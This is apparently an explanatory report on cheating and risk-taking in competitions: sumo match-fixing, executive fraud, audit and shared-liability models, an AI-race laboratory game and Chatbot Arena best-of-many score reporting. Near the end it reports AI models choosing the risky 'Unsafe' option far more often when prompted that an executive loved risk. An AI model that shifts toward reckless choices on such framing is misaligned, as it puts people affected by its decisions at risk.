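- Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 others as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the supposedly corrupt men met, the one who needed the win won 26 percentage points more often than usual. Bouts involving the supposedly honest men showed no significant change.

The evidence from the three tournaments is the weakest, because the sample is small and the difference was not significant in one of the three versions of the analysis. Together, though, the findings are strong evidence of match-fixing. If match-fixing accounts for all the extra wins, wrestlers fixed about half of the last-day bouts in which only one man needed an eighth win.

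The training stables where wrestlers live seem to have been involved too. When wrestlers from one stable did unusually well in these bouts against another stable, the second stable's wrestlers tended to do well against the first in return. Favours that individual wrestlers repaid in their next bout accounted for only about two-thirds of the extra wins, so Duggan and Levitt think money probably changed hands as well. A laboratory experiment in which strangers meet once could not produce such arrangements, because nobody could return a favour.

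The jump in rewards at the eighth win seems to have caused the match-fixing, so the study does not show that stronger competition increases it. Similarly, in the word experiment by Cadsby and colleagues, a bonus for reaching a target led to more false claims. Competition for the special prizes, which included $100,000 for the overall champion, made wrestlers less willing to lose on purpose. An organiser could remove most of the gains from trading wins by making the eighth win worth about the same as the others.

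### Pay gaps and corporate fraud

The contest to become a company's chief executive is a tournament with a very large prize. About 71% of new chief executives in American companies between 1993 and 2005 came from inside the company, so vice presidents had a realistic chance of promotion. A vice president who exaggerates a division's profits might look like the best candidate.

Haß, Müller and Vergauwe (2015), in *Tournament incentives and corporate fraud*, tested whether a bigger prize goes with more fraud. They measured the prize as the gap between the chief executive's total pay and the median vice president's. Their analysis used the logarithm of this gap, so an increase from $2 million to $4 million counts the same as one from $4 million to $8 million.

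The researchers took their fraud cases from an earlier study, which had identified 216 large American companies that faced credible shareholder lawsuits for fraud between 1994 and 2004. About three-quarters of the cases involved false accounts. Companies on the list had significantly larger pay gaps than the others. The link remained after the researchers allowed for other known causes of fraud, and they describe it as large enough to matter in practice.

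However, the pay gap may not measure the incentive to win promotion. Other researchers have used similar gaps to measure a chief executive's power or skill. A powerful chief executive might obtain higher pay and also find it easier to falsify the accounts, so the pay gap could be linked to fraud even if the vice presidents' rivalry did not cause it. Haß and colleagues controlled for measures of the chief executive's power and for the quality of the company's governance, but they caution that some other difference between the companies could still explain the link.

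A chief executive has already won the tournament, so it also matters who committed the fraud. Haß and colleagues cite research on 2,206 employees responsible for corporate fraud, of whom 1,433 were senior executives. About a third of these executives were chief executives, so most were not. But their own study compares companies and cannot show whether the people competing for promotion were the ones who cheated.

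Chief executives may also compete for better-paid posts at other companies. *The Dark Side of Industry Tournament Incentives* reports more earnings manipulation at companies whose chief executives earned much less than the highest-paid one in their industry. The link was concentrated among chief executives who faced fewer restrictions on changing jobs, which suggests that the chance of a better post was part of the reason. Gad, Nguyen and Scapin (2022) list other studies that link tournament incentives among executives to aggressive tax reporting and shareholder lawsuits. None of these studies used random assignment, so several could share the same bias.

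### Counting only the cheating that someone detects

A list of fraud cases contains only companies that someone caught. The share of companies on it depends on two things:

share detected = share that commit fraud × share of those that get caught

Suppose that 10% of companies commit fraud whatever their pay gap, but that investigators catch 20% of the offenders with small gaps and 30% of those with large ones. A list of the companies caught will then include 2% of all companies with small gaps and 3% of those with large gaps. The second group will appear to commit 50% more fraud, although the true rates are equal. Detection rates could differ in this way if high pay at the top attracts more attention from journalists and lawyers. The error can also go the other way if executives who compete harder are better at hiding fraud.

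Haß and colleagues tried to address this by repeating their analysis with an estimate of how likely each company was to have misreported its accounts, whether or not anyone had caught it. They again found a link with the pay gap. This helps only if undetected fraud leaves much the same traces in a company's accounts as detected fraud. They also used a second list of cases, from the US financial regulator, but it too included only companies that had come to the regulator's attention.

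Sports records also miss some rule-breaking, because referees do not see everything. Del Corral and colleagues describe research on North American ice hockey, where the league added a second referee to randomly selected games. The number of recorded fouls did not fall. Players may have ignored the extra referee, or they may have committed fewer fouls while the two referees noticed a larger share of them. Even with random assignment, researchers cannot tell which happened if they see only the offences that referees punish.

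Official penalties would have revealed little of the cheating in the New York vehicle tests. In 2010, the state revoked the licences of 66 stations and suspended those of another 109. Yet studies in several places, mostly of an older type of test, estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail the test pass it through fraud. Competition might also affect who gets caught, since a garage with many neighbours has more rivals who could report it. Counting penalties could then make competitive areas look more dishonest than they are.

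Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for traces of cheating in everyone's results. Bennett and colleagues did this with pass rates. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder, 2012) used a similar approach when a state tightened its emissions limits. Of the vehicles that the new limits should have put at risk of failing, more than half passed immediately, a change too sudden for repairs to explain. As with die rolls, this method usually cannot prove that a particular person cheated. But it can detect cheating that a study of proven cases would miss. Duggan and Levitt found strong evidence of match-fixing in sumo when the authorities had not formally disciplined any wrestler for it.

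## Fines, audits and shared liability in contests

The decision to cheat may involve people other than the competitor, so detecting a cheat solves only part of an organiser's problem. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, engineers designed the software that cheated the tests, but senior executives directed and approved the scheme. Wu and Bayer, with funding from the International Olympic Committee, asked whether organisers can reduce cheating by making everyone involved in the decision share the fine.

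### A contest between two teams

In the model, each of two teams has a contestant, who exerts effort, and a manager, who exerts none but receives part of the contestant's winnings. Both members state whether they want the team to cheat, and a random draw decides whose choice counts. The contestants learn whether each team is cheating and then choose how much effort to exert. The teams divide the prize, so the contest is not winner-take-all.

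- The prize share (S) is the fraction of the prize that a team wins. It equals the team's effective effort divided by the effective effort of both teams.
- The effectiveness of cheating (δ) is the number by which cheating multiplies effort. In the experiment it was 2, so a cheating team won two-thirds of the prize against an honest team that made the same effort.
- The audit probability (p) is the chance that auditors catch a team that has cheated, here 25%.
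- The fine (f) is what that team then pays. It keeps its share of the prize.
- The share of liability (η) is the part of the fine that the contestant pays. The manager pays the rest.

contestant's payoff = r × V × S − e − p × f × η

V is the prize, r is the contestant's share of the team's winnings, and e is the cost of effort. The last term applies only if the team cheats. The manager's payoff has the same form but without the cost of effort. The formula has no term for a reluctance to cheat.

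### Why cheating pays less against a cheat

The teams in the experiment competed for 90 units of experimental money, worth nine Australian dollars, and each team's contestant kept two-thirds of the team's winnings. Cheating earns the contestant 10 more units whether or not the rival cheats, because it raises the team's prize share from a half to two-thirds against an honest rival and from a third to a half against a cheating one.

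Contestants should work hardest when the teams are evenly matched, because extra effort then changes the division of the prize most. The model predicts that each spends 15 units on effort in an even contest and 13.3 in an uneven one. If only one team cheats, a contestant on that team therefore spends 1.7 units less on effort and gains 11.7 in total. If a team cheats to match a cheating rival, the contest becomes even again, so its contestant spends 1.7 units more and gains only 8.3. The manager, who spends nothing on effort, gains 5 units in either case.

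People do not always follow this logic. In the die-rolling experiment in Lyon, contestants lied more when their rival could lie too.

### Moving part of the fine to the manager

With a 25% chance of an audit, the expected fine is 13.75 units when the fine is 55 and 16.25 when it is 65. A contestant who pays the whole fine should never cheat, since the most she can gain from cheating is 11.7 units. Her manager, who risks nothing, should always choose to cheat. The model therefore predicts that half of all choices will be to cheat under either fine.

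Under shared liability, the contestant pays two-thirds of the fine and the manager one-third:

| Shared liability | Gain from cheating | Expected cost, fine of 55 | Expected cost, fine of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestant | 8.3 to 11.7 | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| Manager | 5 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Predicted cheating | | 75% | 25% |

The higher fine deters both managers, because cheating would cost 5.4 and earn only 5. It no longer deters both contestants, since cheating against an entirely honest team earns 11.7 and costs 10.8. Once one contestant cheats, the other does better by staying honest, so the predicted cheating rate is one person in four.

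With the lower fine, managers still gain slightly more than they risk, so both should cheat. Sharing the fine also lowers the cost of cheating enough to tempt one contestant, so three people in four should cheat. In theory, then, shared liability backfires when it tempts contestants before it deters managers. With these numbers, the effect reverses at a fine of 60.

### What happened in the experiment

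Wu and Bayer tested these predictions with 248 people at the University of Adelaide. Each person kept the same role, teammate and rival team for 20 rounds. When the predicted increase in cheating did not appear, they added two versions of the experiment with a fine of 40 and another 136 people. At that fine, the theory predicts that everyone will cheat under shared liability.

| Fine | Who pays | Contestants choosing to cheat | Managers choosing to cheat | Overall | Predicted |
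|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Contestant | 42% | 80% | 61% | 50% |
| 65 | Both | 50% | 56% | 53% | 25% |
| 55 | Contestant | 45% | 80% | 62% | 50% |
| 55 | Both | 62% | 62% | 62% | 75% |
| 40 | Contestant | 34% | 86% | 58% | 50% |
| 40 | Both | 51% | 74% | 63% | 100% |

The overall rates for the 40-unit fine differ slightly from the average of the two roles' rates, probably because the overall rates include only the choices that the draw selected.

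At every fine, sharing the liability made managers cheat less and contestants cheat more. When the fine was 40, overall cheating rose slightly, but the increase was not significant. At 55, the two changes roughly cancelled out. At 65, cheating by managers fell more than cheating by contestants rose.

Wu and Bayer conclude that shared liability reduces cheating when fines are high, but the evidence is not strong. They found no overall effect in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, shared liability lowered the estimated cheating rate by 10.9 percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.073). The evidence is clearer for teams in which neither member chose to cheat. Their share reached about 35% in those rounds, significantly higher than in the other three original versions. In *Three Essays on Unethical Behaviour and Deterrence Mechanisms in Contests* (2019), Wu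 had analysed all 20 rounds of the same experiment and found no significant difference in how often teams cheated (p = 0.17).

They also conclude that organisers can share liability without worrying that it will backfire. In the last ten rounds with a fine of 55, the estimated difference was 0.3 points. Allowing for chance, the data are hard to reconcile with the predicted increase of 25 points but are still consistent with an increase of about 10.

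The original experiment was also a weak test of how managers respond to the size of a fine. Under shared liability, a manager who cheated could expect a net gain of 0.4 units when the fine was 55 and a net loss of 0.4 units when it was 65. That is about four Australian cents a round, which few people would notice. The 40-unit fine was a better test because cheating gave the manager an average net gain of 1.7 units. Even so, a quarter of managers' choices were honest.

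Managers' behavior helps explain contestants' choices under shared liability. Because the rival team wanted to cheat more than half the time, cheating was worth a little under 10 units to a contestant. That was more than the expected cost of 9.2 units with the lower fine but less than the 10.8 with the higher one, and contestants did cheat more with the lower fine.

In the original versions, contestants who had to pay the whole fine chose to cheat more than 40% of the time, even though they could expect to lose at least 4 units by cheating, so money does not explain their choice. Contestants also spent more on effort than the model predicts, especially when both teams cheated, and some pairs of rivals kept responding to each other's high effort with more effort. A desire to win could explain both the cheating and the extra effort, but so could confusion about a complicated game.

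Other theorists have predicted that enforcement can backfire. In the model in *Cheating in contests* (2016), stricter doping controls can increase doping if drugs are a substitute for legal effort. *Why Zero Tolerance Of Misconduct Is Undesirable In Contests* argues that banning all misconduct may not minimise it. The Adelaide results are a reason to test such predictions before acting on them.

### Passing on the prize and auditing everyone

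A team that cheated in Adelaide kept its winnings, but many organisers disqualify cheats. Curry and Mongrain show in *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* that what happens to the forfeited prize then matters. For example, in the earlier two-player contest for $10, cheating raises a player's chance of beating an honest rival from 50% to 80%. Auditors check each player separately with a probability of 40% and disqualify any cheat they check.

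| Average winnings | Rival is honest | Rival cheats, organiser keeps a forfeited prize | Rival cheats, forfeited prize goes to the other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay honest | $5.00 | $2.00 | $5.20 |
| Cheat | $4.80 | $3.00 | $4.20 |

If the organiser keeps a caught cheater's prize, contestants cheat only if they expect their rival to cheat. Passing the prize to the rival makes honesty the better choice whatever the rival does. Curry and Mongrain also find that organisers can spend less on monitoring if they check winners more often than losers or offer losers prizes too.

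The economist Scott Gilpatric compared separate audits with a joint audit, in which a single draw decides whether auditors check everyone or no one. In the same $10 contest, suppose each player faces a 30% chance of an audit, and the prize passes to the other player if auditors disqualify only the winner. Against a cheating rival, an honest player wins $4.40 on average under either system. A cheat wins $4.55 with separate audits, partly because auditors sometimes catch only the rival. With a joint audit they catch both cheats or neither, and the average falls to $3.50. Cheating still earns more than honesty against an honest rival, so the joint audit does not eliminate it. But in the stable outcome each player cheats 40% of the time, whereas with separate audits both always cheat.

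*Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* (Stowe and Gilpatric, 2010) extends the analysis to contests in which one player is ahead. When audits are rare, the leader has more reason to cheat, but when they are common, the trailing player does. A leader who cheats risks losing a prize she would probably have won honestly, while the trailing player has less to lose. An organiser can therefore prevent all cheating more cheaply by auditing the trailing player more often than the leader.

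### Do people respond to audits or to penalties?

Evans, Gilpatric and colleagues (2006), in *Managerial incentives for compliance with environmental information disclosure programs*, had 96 students at the University of Tennessee test the system of auditing either everyone or no one. In groups of three, each student chose whether the computer would draw their score from a low range or a high one. Choosing the high range counted as cheating, although the instructions did not call it that. The winner received 19 laboratory dollars and the others 7. An audit disqualified everyone who had chosen the high range, and in some versions they also lost 5 dollars.

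| Chance of an audit | Extra penalty | Predicted cheating | Actual cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 100% | 74% |
| 20% | None | 76% | 63% |
| 32% | None | 29% | 42% |
| 50% | None | 0% | 46% |
| 20% | 5 | 27% | 53% |
| 30% | 5 | 0% | 54% |

Raising the audit probability from 20% to 32% significantly reduced cheating, but the extra penalty had no significant effect. Students also responded to audits much less than the theory predicts. Evans and colleagues estimate that a 13-percentage-point increase in audit probability would cut cheating by only 6 points in the range where the theory predicts a cut of about 50. Students were about 18 points more likely to cheat just after an audit, apparently because they thought another one was less likely to follow.

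Each version had only 12 to 18 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the penalty. It also had no version with separate audits, so it did not test Gilpatric's claim that joint audits deter better.

### How the number of contestants matters

*Contests With Doping* (Ryvkin, 2013) proves that the testing needed to prevent doping increases with the number of contestants under fairly general conditions. It also finds that even a small penalty on top of expulsion makes testing more effective, especially in large contests, and that the penalty needed can rise and then fall as the number of contestants grows.

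A raffle with a $1,000 prize shows how this can happen. Each honest contestant has one ticket and a cheat has two. The table shows what would stop a contestant from cheating if everyone else is honest.

| Contestants | Testing needed with expulsion only | Testing needed with expulsion and a $100 fine | Fine needed if the organiser tests 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 22% | $167 |
| 5 | 40% | 31% | $333 |
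| 20 | 48% | 23% | $131 |
| 100 | 50% | 8% | $29 |

In a bigger field, a second ticket comes closer to doubling the chance of winning, so cheating brings a larger proportional advantage. If expulsion is the only punishment, the organiser has to test more people. But the chance of winning also becomes so small that a second ticket is worth only a few dollars, so a $100 fine outweighs it even if tests are rare. Ryvkin's result about penalties combines these two effects. If the prize grew in proportion to the field, the second effect would disappear.

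### Hidden cheating and dependent auditors

In Adelaide, all four people learned what the others had chosen before the contestants decided on their effort. Wu and Bayer defend this by pointing out that rivals may notice an athlete's changed body or a company's surprising profits. But most cheats try to hide it, and a coach may even drug an athlete without the athlete knowing. Nobody in the experiment deceived anyone, so choosing to cheat was more like buying an advantage at the risk of a fine than telling a lie. The random draw also leaves out power within a team, such as a manager's ability to dismiss a contestant who refuses to cheat.

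Auditors in the experiment caught cheats immediately or not at all. In sport, testers may not learn to detect a drug until years later, when the athlete has retired and a ban no longer matters. Wu therefore proposes that athletes pay part of their earnings into a fund, which they can draw on only after they retire and only if they have never been caught doping. In a laboratory experiment that compared the fund with fines and bans, the fund did well at preventing doping and maintaining the quality of the contest.

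The model also fixes the chance of an audit in advance. *Cheating in a contest with strategic inspection* (Elaad and Jelnov, 2018) instead treats the inspector as a third player who decides whether to pay for a test. In that model, cheaper tests reduce both cheating and testing.

Neither model includes auditors who depend on the people they audit, the way New York's emissions-testing stations depend on car owners for business. If such auditors ignored half the cheating they found, the chance of a fine in the Adelaide experiment would fall from 25% to 12.5%. Contestants and managers would then gain more from cheating than they risked, even with the higher fine and no matter who paid it, so the model would predict that everyone cheats. Outside auditors whom AI companies choose and pay could face a similar conflict of interest.

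## An experiment modelled on a race to build AI

Fernández Domingos and Han studied what leads people to choose fast but risky development, using a contest designed to resemble a race between technology companies. They recruited people through Prolific, matched them in pairs and asked each person to represent a company competing for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 participants. The experiment measures risk-taking that the rules allowed, rather than cheating.

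In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw what the other had chosen. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Each round also paid a small amount:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe therefore paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. It lasted nine rounds on average, and nobody knew in advance which would be the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Players who tied got 50 each.

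The drawback of Unsafe was a risk of losing everything:

risk of a setback = cap × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, and a setback meant losing both the prize and the round payments. Players who lost the race kept their round payments, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

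### A race of nine rounds

Two players who always choose Safe earn nine units each from the rounds and split the prize, so each gets 59. Suppose instead that one player always chooses Unsafe, while the other starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. The Unsafe player earns 2.4 units in the first round and 2 in each of the other eight, and wins by 13.5 steps to 13. The prize brings the total to 118.4 units, but this player faces the full risk of a setback, so the expected payoff is about 107 units under the 10% cap and about 12 under the 90% cap.

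| Expected payoff over nine rounds | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, against the same | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe, against the same | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe, against a copier who starts Safe | 107 | 47 | 12 |
| The copier in that race | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Unsafe once and then Safe, against always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

The first two rows agree with the formulas that Fernández Domingos and Han derive for the average race. Under the 10% cap, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe, but the Safe pair does better once the cap exceeds about 13%.

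Even under the 90% cap, a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who never responds, and it carries only a 10% risk over nine rounds. A player who is always cautious is therefore easy to exploit. But under the same cap, a player who beats a copier by choosing Unsafe every time expects 12 units, while the copier, who loses by half a step, keeps 17.

### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. From the second round on, however, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both caps (Cohen's d = −0.03).

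The researchers had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk would influence their choices. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice did not predict who would play Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote, reports a correlation of −0.015, which is practically zero.

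Players chose Unsafe most often under the 10% cap, about 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other caps was between small and medium (d of about 0.3) and barely significant (p = 0.049). The researchers added the 10% version after revising their model to fit how people had played. They ran the three versions on different dates, and the groups differed. South Africans made up 69% of the analysed players under the 10% cap, 23% under the 60% cap and 43% under the 90% cap. When the researchers allowed for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the caps were no longer significant.

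The cap was the only rule that varied. Every participant had a rival and a prize for beating them, so the experiment cannot show whether competition made people choose Unsafe. A person developing the technology alone might have chosen Unsafe just as often, since it paid more in every round. Testing this would require a solo version with the same odds and payments, like the one Dato and colleagues used to study lying.

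### Following the rival

The other findings are exploratory. Neither prediction had held, so the researchers looked for patterns in the order of the players' moves. They estimated how a player's odds of choosing Unsafe from the second round on depended on both players' moves in the previous round, their positions in the race and the player's own first move.

The rival's last move had the clearest link to whether a player chose Unsafe. In the fullest version of the analysis, its coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002) for players whose own last move had been Safe. If such a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival played Safe, the chance would be about 65% after the rival played Unsafe. Players who had opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, with a coefficient of 0.217, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 55%. This result was only marginally significant.

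Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that players copied Unsafe moves out of reciprocity or to defend their position. Similarly, in the die-rolling experiment in Lyon, lying was more common when the rival could lie too. But in the race experiment, a rival's last move is partly a response to the player's own earlier moves, so the link between the two players' Unsafe moves does not show that one causes the next. A computerised rival that chose its moves at random would be a better test.

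The link is also weaker in the preregistered type of analysis, which lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play. The coefficient falls to 0.282 and is not quite significant (p = 0.057). The results for the player's own last move differ too. In the preregistered type of analysis, players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were significantly less likely to choose it again, while the first analysis showed no clear link.

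None of these patterns predicts individual choices well. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model on the cap, the round number, the gap between the players and both players' last moves. It scored 54% on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 50%.

### Falling behind

The evidence that people take risks because they are behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe, with a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048). Without the first-round choice in the analysis, the coefficient was −0.238 and not statistically significant.

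The link also depended on what the player had just done. Adding up the coefficients gives the following estimates for a player who would have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level with the rival:

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Chance of Unsafe when one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 43% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 48% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 54% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 55% |

So being ahead was associated with more caution among players whose last move was Safe, but with slightly less among those whose last move was Unsafe. The difference between the first and third rows is significant (p = 0.011).

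Part of the difficulty is that a player's position depends entirely on past choices:

steps = number of rounds + half the number of Unsafe choices

The player who has chosen Unsafe more often is always ahead, and wins if the race ends there. Pham and colleagues calculate that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Because the rules guarantee that winners will be the more reckless group, this gap does not show that leading makes people reckless. Being ahead could even make people more cautious, but this effect could be hidden because people inclined to take risks tend to end up in front. Randomly assigning one player a head start would separate the effect of being ahead from players' existing inclination to take risks.

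Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, varied the starting positions in laboratory races where pairs of players paid for research effort until one reached a target and won a prize. Players who were level invested the most, and those who were behind invested the least. In an earlier patent race experiment, Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind. Catching up cost money in these races, which gave followers a reason to give up, whereas in the AI race game the faster option also paid more immediately.

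Professional weightlifters also respond to their chances of catching up. They must announce each weight before they try to lift it, and heavier weights are riskier. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analysed the announcements of 3,763 athletes at major championships. Athletes in sixth place announced 1.8 kg more than they would have in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The extra weight shrank further down the ranking and disappeared below 17th place. Because these comparisons allow for differences between athletes, and failed lifts often change the ranking, they are better evidence of how position affects risk-taking than the AI race game.

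Not every contest shows this pattern. *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* studied professional teams in a natural experiment and found no support for the theory that contestants who are behind take more risks or that leaders sabotage their rivals.

People may be more likely to cheat when they risk losing a good position than when they are already behind. In four studies reported in *Cheating to get ahead or to avoid falling behind?*, Pettit, Doyle and colleagues (2016) found that people were more likely to cheat to avoid losing status than to gain it. A leader with a rival close behind could therefore be more tempted to cheat than the rival.

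### Four simple strategies

To explain the players' behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies.

In the model, members of a large population play the race against one another and tend to adopt strategies that earn more. When they respond strongly to earnings, the most common strategy becomes Always Unsafe under the 10% cap, the copier that starts with Unsafe under the 60% cap, and the copier that starts with Safe under the 90% cap. Always Safe does badly under all three caps because an opponent can beat it by playing Unsafe just once, at the start.

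According to Pham and colleagues, the model with these settings predicts that people will choose Unsafe 99%, 98% and 2% of the time, but they actually chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The model comes closer when its members respond much more weakly to earnings. In the best-fitting version, someone comparing two strategies has about a 62% chance of adopting the one that earns 50 units more, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people played and adjusted the model to the same data, so its fit shows only that people could have followed these strategies.

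Pham and colleagues also had AI models play the game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk rather than avoided it raised the rate by 50 to 98 percentage points. The choices may not reflect an understanding of the game, since in a separate test a small model called Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time.

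### When a disaster hits everyone

In the experiment, recklessness put only the reckless player at risk, whereas in the best-known theoretical model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), it endangers everyone. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, for example, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

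A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 after a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, while at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level times the enmity. The cut also adds a risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with a probability of one in n when there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance when

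safety = µ / (e × n)

If the result is above 1, teams take every precaution. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity removes the danger altogether. Adding teams increases it:

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Teams know their own capability, or everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% |
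| Five teams | 80% | 83% |

Adding teams to the race lowers the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win a large race. A newer model supports the usual conclusion that more competitors make the race more dangerous, but for a different reason. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that splitting an industry among more developers moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

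When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it were more careful, the second team would want to overtake it and could do so by taking even fewer precautions. A close race is therefore the most dangerous. The AI race game gives this some support, since players became more cautious with a bigger lead when both had just chosen Safe.

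The two races differ in ways that limit the comparison:

| | *Racing to the Precipice* | The experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Any number, with different capabilities | Two, with equal capabilities |
| Choice | One safety level, chosen once | Safe or Unsafe in every round |
| Reason to cut safety | A better chance of winning | A better chance of winning and higher pay each round |
| Who suffers from a failure | Everyone | Only the player who took the risk |

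The last difference matters most. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also points out that Armstrong and colleagues give every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster. In the experiment, the copier who lost to an always-Unsafe rival under the 90% cap was sure of about 17 units. If the rival's setback had wiped out both players' earnings, the copier's expected earnings would have been less than 2 units, and staying behind would no longer have been safe. People might also take fewer risks when a failure would hurt others, but the experiment did not test this.

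Theoretical predictions can also change when competitors choose repeatedly. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose only once and are safest when they know nothing about one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time and face a shared risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's technology outpaces safety research. In their model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

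Fudenberg and Koh also find that the level of danger determines which outcomes are stable. When it is low, both firms race. When it is high, restraint is stable and racing is not, and in between either can last. The AI race game has similar ranges if players must commit to always choosing Safe or always choosing Unsafe. Below a cap of about 52%, only mutual Unsafe play is stable, and above about 92%, only mutual Safe play is. The 60% and 90% caps both fall in the middle range, where a player's best choice depends on what the rival does. That may be one reason people behaved so similarly under the two caps.

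## What the evidence says about competing AI developers

Researchers cannot randomly assign which AI companies compete, so the experiments apply to these companies only as far as the two situations are alike. The most relevant companies are frontier AI developers, whose systems are among the most capable yet built.

### The prize and the rivals

A company with the second-best AI model can still sell it, so the AI race is not winner-take-all at present and looks more like a contest with several unequal prizes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 42 providers with models on one public ranking. In Freeman and Gelber's maze experiment, participants cheated by similar amounts whether there was one prize or several, so the number of prizes gives no reason to expect more or less cheating among AI developers.

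The gap between winning and losing could widen if AI systems take over AI research. One warning sign in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is that a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks. If a rival still needed 20 weeks, the leader would pull four generations further ahead in those 20 weeks. Conrads and colleagues found more lying when the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes was wider, so developers who expect a runaway lead may be more tempted to cut corners now.

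Few developers compete at the frontier, and when rivals are closely matched, a small dishonest advantage can change their ranking. In New York, the first nearby competitor raised a garage's pass rate about three times as much as the average competitor did. Both points suggest more cheating. But the garages' customers wanted leniency, whereas an AI company's customers may want a safe product.

### What rivals can see, and who is behind

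Developers can test a rival's model on the day of its release, but they cannot see whether the rival cut a safety test short. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it will often lack the information to judge how careful its competitors are.

Believing that rivals might cheat probably encourages cheating. In the Lyon experiment, people lied more when their rival could lie too, and contestants in Dato and colleagues' experiment overestimated how much others lied. Executives at AI developers who make the same mistake might relax their standards to match shortcuts their rivals haven't taken.

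The evidence on being behind is mixed. In the simulated race, Fernández Domingos and Han linked a lead to more caution only after certain moves. Pettit and colleagues found more cheating among people trying to keep their status than among those trying to gain it.

### Publishing the best of many scores

The clearest test of these ideas against developers' actual conduct is a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues analysed two million of these comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025.

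Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues argue that this inflates scores, because the top score in a large group reflects luck as well as quality.

Suppose 27 versions are equally good and luck typically moves each score by about 10 points (the standard error). The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning 53% of votes against the other model instead of 50%, which is a small difference in quality but could decide which of two close rivals ranks first.

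Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to the data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 30% between them. A company can train its models on these questions and votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

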